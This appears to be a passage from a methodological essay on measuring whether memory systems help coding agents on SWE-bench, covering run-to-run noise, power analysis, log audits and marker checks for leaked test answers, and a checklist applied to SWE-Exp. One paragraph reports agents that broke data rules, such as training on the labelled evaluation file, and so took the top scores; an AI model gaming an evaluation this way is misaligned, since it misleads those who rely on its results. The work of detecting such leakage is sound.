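On average, when two baseline runs were compared, each solved about 18 tasks that the other missed. So about 36 tasks had different results even though the agent was unchanged. If each of those tasks is equally likely to favor either run, the difference between the two totals has a standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) of $\sqrt{36} = 6$ tasks, or 1.2 percentage points on 500 tasks.

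More generally, if a share $d$ of the $n$ tasks changes between identical runs and the evaluator runs each version $m$ times, the standard error is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n \times m}}.$$

With four runs of each version, the standard error falls to 0.6 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side, so MemGovern's interval should run from about -0.8 to +1.6. The researchers calculated the published interval by resampling the tasks, and it is almost the same.

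The formula assumes that tasks change independently, but the baseline runs varied somewhat more than that assumption predicts. They resolved 75.0%, 72.0%, 73.0% and 71.8% of tasks, a standard deviation of 1.5 points instead of the predicted value of about 0.85. Even in a fairly large study, one run can noticeably change the estimate. Without the 75.0% run, MemGovern's estimated gain would be 1.1 points instead of 0.4, though there is no good reason to discard that run.

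#### Smaller studies

Noise is a much bigger problem in small studies. Renor (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, tested a coding agent built on a small model, Gemma 4 31B. When the agent ran the same 48 tasks twice without memory, the results of 9 (19%) changed. The study used a simple memory that reminded the agent of its latest finding whenever the program shortened the conversation to save space.

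On the first 48 tasks, the agent solved 29 with the reminder and 25 without it, a gain of 8.3 percentage points. On 50 new tasks, it solved 18 with the reminder and 23 without it, a loss of 10 percentage points. Over all 98 tasks, it solved 47 with the reminder and 48 without it. If Renor had stopped after the first set, the reminder would have looked promising.

The table's last column gives the effect that a study has an 80% chance of detecting, about 2.8 standard errors. For the 98 tasks, I assume the same 19% rate of change.

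| Comparison | Tasks | Runs of each version | Standard error (points) | Detectable effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Delivered, Not Used*, two single runs | 500 | 1 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| *Delivered, Not Used*, full study | 500 | 4 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Renor, first set | 48 | 1 | 6.3 | 18 |
| Renor, both sets | 98 | 1 | 4.4 | 12 |

Repeating the runs helps, but having few tasks is still a limitation. In *VibeMemBench*, which has only 111 tasks, the interval for the largest gain ran from -0.2 to +9.5 points.

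#### How many runs to plan for

The scores of the gpt-6-luna model used in *Delivered, Not Used* may vary less from run to run than those of most models. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, agent program and temperature ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. Each combination's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words, but setting it to zero didn't remove the variation.

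*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) cites that study's power analysis, which found that it takes about 9 runs to detect a gain of 2 points and about 36 to detect a gain of 1 point. The usual formula gives the same numbers if the standard deviation of a single run is 1.5 points. With the lower noise implied by the 36 changed tasks above, 3 runs of each version would be enough to detect a 2-point gain and 12 would be enough for a 1-point gain. At either noise level, four runs would clearly detect a leak that adds 4 points, like the one in the hypothetical example at the start, but could easily miss one that adds 1 point.

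An evaluator can sometimes reduce the noise without extra runs. Some systems search the memory only once, using the issue text, before the agent starts. For these systems, the evaluator can compare the search results from the filtered and unfiltered memories in advance. If the results are identical for 400 of the 500 tasks, the leak can't affect those tasks, and only the other 100 need separate runs. At the same 7% rate of change, the standard error for one run of each version falls from 1.2 to about 0.5 points. This doesn't work if the agent writes its own queries during the task, because they vary from run to run.

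### Auditing recorded runs

If a finished study is impractical to repeat, its recorded runs may still show how often later material reached the agent. For each entry the agent received, the log should contain the task's cutoff, the entry's availability time, a link to its source, the exact text and the step at which the agent saw it.

The log should contain the exact text the agent saw, because the memory may return more than that. For instance, Mem0's notes at the start of a task are cut off at 4,000 characters. *Delivered, Not Used* records the requests sent to the language model and locates the memory's text inside them. The log should also include short previews, even if the agent never opens the full entry.

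A program can then count the tasks on which the agent received an inadmissible entry. Suppose this happened on 60 of 500 tasks and the agent solved 45 of them. If the leak worked only through those entries, it added at most 45 solved tasks, or 9 percentage points. If the no-memory baseline solves 35 of the same 60 tasks, a better estimate is 10 tasks, or 2 percentage points. This estimate is rough because admissible entries may have helped on the same tasks. It also fails if the agent saves new lessons between tasks, since a lesson based on a leaked fix can affect later tasks.

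#### Reading the cases that changed

The next step is to read the runs in which memory seems to have changed the outcome. Most of these changes turn out to be noise. In *Delivered, Not Used*, the agent with memory succeeded 71 times on tasks that all four baseline runs had failed. It hadn't acted on anything from the memory in 64 of those runs, and an entry had demonstrably helped in only 6. Another 87 runs with memory failed on tasks that every baseline run had solved, and a harmful entry contributed to only one of those failures.

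It can also be hard to tell whether the agent used an entry or would have done the same thing anyway. *Delivered, Not Used* gives an example in which an entry recommends a delay between retries and the agent then adds one. If the agent had already planned the delay before seeing the entry, the entry gets no credit. If it had only wondered whether a delay was needed, the cause is unclear. If it had only printed the code, the entry gets the credit. Anyone judging this also has to look beyond the agent's next action, because about half of the entries that the agent acted on did not influence it until a later step.

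Auditing only changed outcomes would miss a lot of leakage. An entry helped in 383 runs that had a test result, and 260 of those runs were on tasks that the agent had solved in all four baseline runs. A leaked answer on one of those tasks would barely affect the score, but it would still be evidence that the filter had failed.

#### Planting a marker in a full run

The planted entries described earlier test the filter by itself. In a full run, later text could still reach the agent by another route, such as a summary or a file in its container. To check for this, the evaluator can add an entry dated after the cutoff that contains a made-up function name, then search the recorded requests for that name. A name works better than a sentence because a model that rewrites the entry is more likely to keep the name intact. This check should be done in separate runs because the fake entry could displace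 a real one in the search results.

The name should appear when the filter is off and never when it is on. The unfiltered check is necessary because a broken memory also returns nothing. In all of Son and colleagues' early comparisons, for example, the system saved its reasoning but never read it back, so both versions ran without memory.

A model can see a marker without using it. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (2026), which studies assistants with long-term memory rather than coding agents, tracks whether each stored item reaches the model's prompt and whether the answer then reveals it. Only one of the four models tested revealed markers more often after seeing relevant items that it shouldn't have received.

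### Why an average gain of zero doesn't rule out leakage

MemGovern's average gain in *Delivered, Not Used* was close to zero, although a few of its cards came from work on the test problems. Across the four memory setups, a run with memory solved 17 to 20 tasks that a baseline run failed, and failed 15 to 21 that the baseline solved. Five tasks solved with leaked answers would be undetectable among so many changes. MemGovern's interval also allows for a real gain of up to 1.5 points, or seven to eight tasks.

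Leakage can also hide the harm a memory does. If irrelevant entries cause the agent to fail 10 tasks and leaked answers help it solve 10 others, the average gain is zero. On new bugs, which have no leaked answers, the same memory would lower the resolve rate by 2 points.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka similarly found that leaving out rule-breaking runs hardly changed the differences in average score between combinations of agent and model. They had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays and scored each result on data the agents never saw. In 10 of 312 runs, the agent broke the rules about data, for example by training on the labelled evaluation file. Those 10 runs included the seven highest scores.

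A result of zero may also apply only to the agent tested, since another model might make more use of the same entries.

### A checklist, applied to SWE-Exp

The questions below can help a reader judge a published gain from memory. The answers are for SWE-Exp, which stores lessons from an agent's attempts at SWE-bench Verified.

| Question | SWE-Exp |
|---|---|
| Did the same agent and model also run without the memory? | with DeepSeek-V3 yes, with Claude 4 Sonnet no |
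| Does the paper say which dates it compares? | no |
| Does the date rule cover every entry? | no, only lessons from the same repository |
| Does the filter run before the search? | unclear |
| Did the researchers look for earlier attempts at the same fix? | they describe no such check |
| Could the agent read later commits or the web? | probably not |
| Are any tasks newer than the model? | no |
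| Did the researchers choose the settings on other tasks? | no |
| Is the gain clearly larger than the noise? | borderline |
| Is there a result without the filter, or an audit of what the agent retrieved? | no |

A "no" doesn't mean that leakage occurred, but it shows where to look.

With Claude 4 Sonnet, SWE-Exp resolved 73.0% of issues, its headline result, and SWE-Search, the agent it builds on, resolved 70.8%. But SWE-Exp also splits the agent into a part that plans and a part that carries out the plan, and the paper reports no Claude result with the split but without the memory. With DeepSeek-V3, undoing the split lowered the score by 2.2 points, as much as the difference between the two agents on Claude, so the headline result is little evidence of how much the memory helped.

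The DeepSeek-V3 results are more useful because they include a run without lessons. The score with lessons was 4.2 points higher (or 4.8, by the paper's other baseline figure), but Chen and colleagues give only one score per setting. If a single run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as in the power analysis above, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 2.1 points. The 95% interval for the gain is then about 0 to 8 points. The true gain is more likely to be in the lower half of that range, because Chen and colleagues picked the best of several settings on the same tasks.

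Two details make a large leak less likely. The agent can only search, view and edit code, so it probably couldn't read the Git history or look up the fix online. And when Chen and colleagues gave the agent the original issue and gold patch of a past task instead of a lesson, the resolve rate fell to 36.0%, slightly below the rate without any memory. If the search had often returned the test issue's own gold patch, this version should have scored far higher than the others.

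I therefore guess that the lessons help DeepSeek-V3 a little, and that leakage isn't the main reason for the gain. The code and data are public, so another team could do the rerun suggested earlier, with a full date limit. With nine runs of each version, a real gain of 2 points would probably show.
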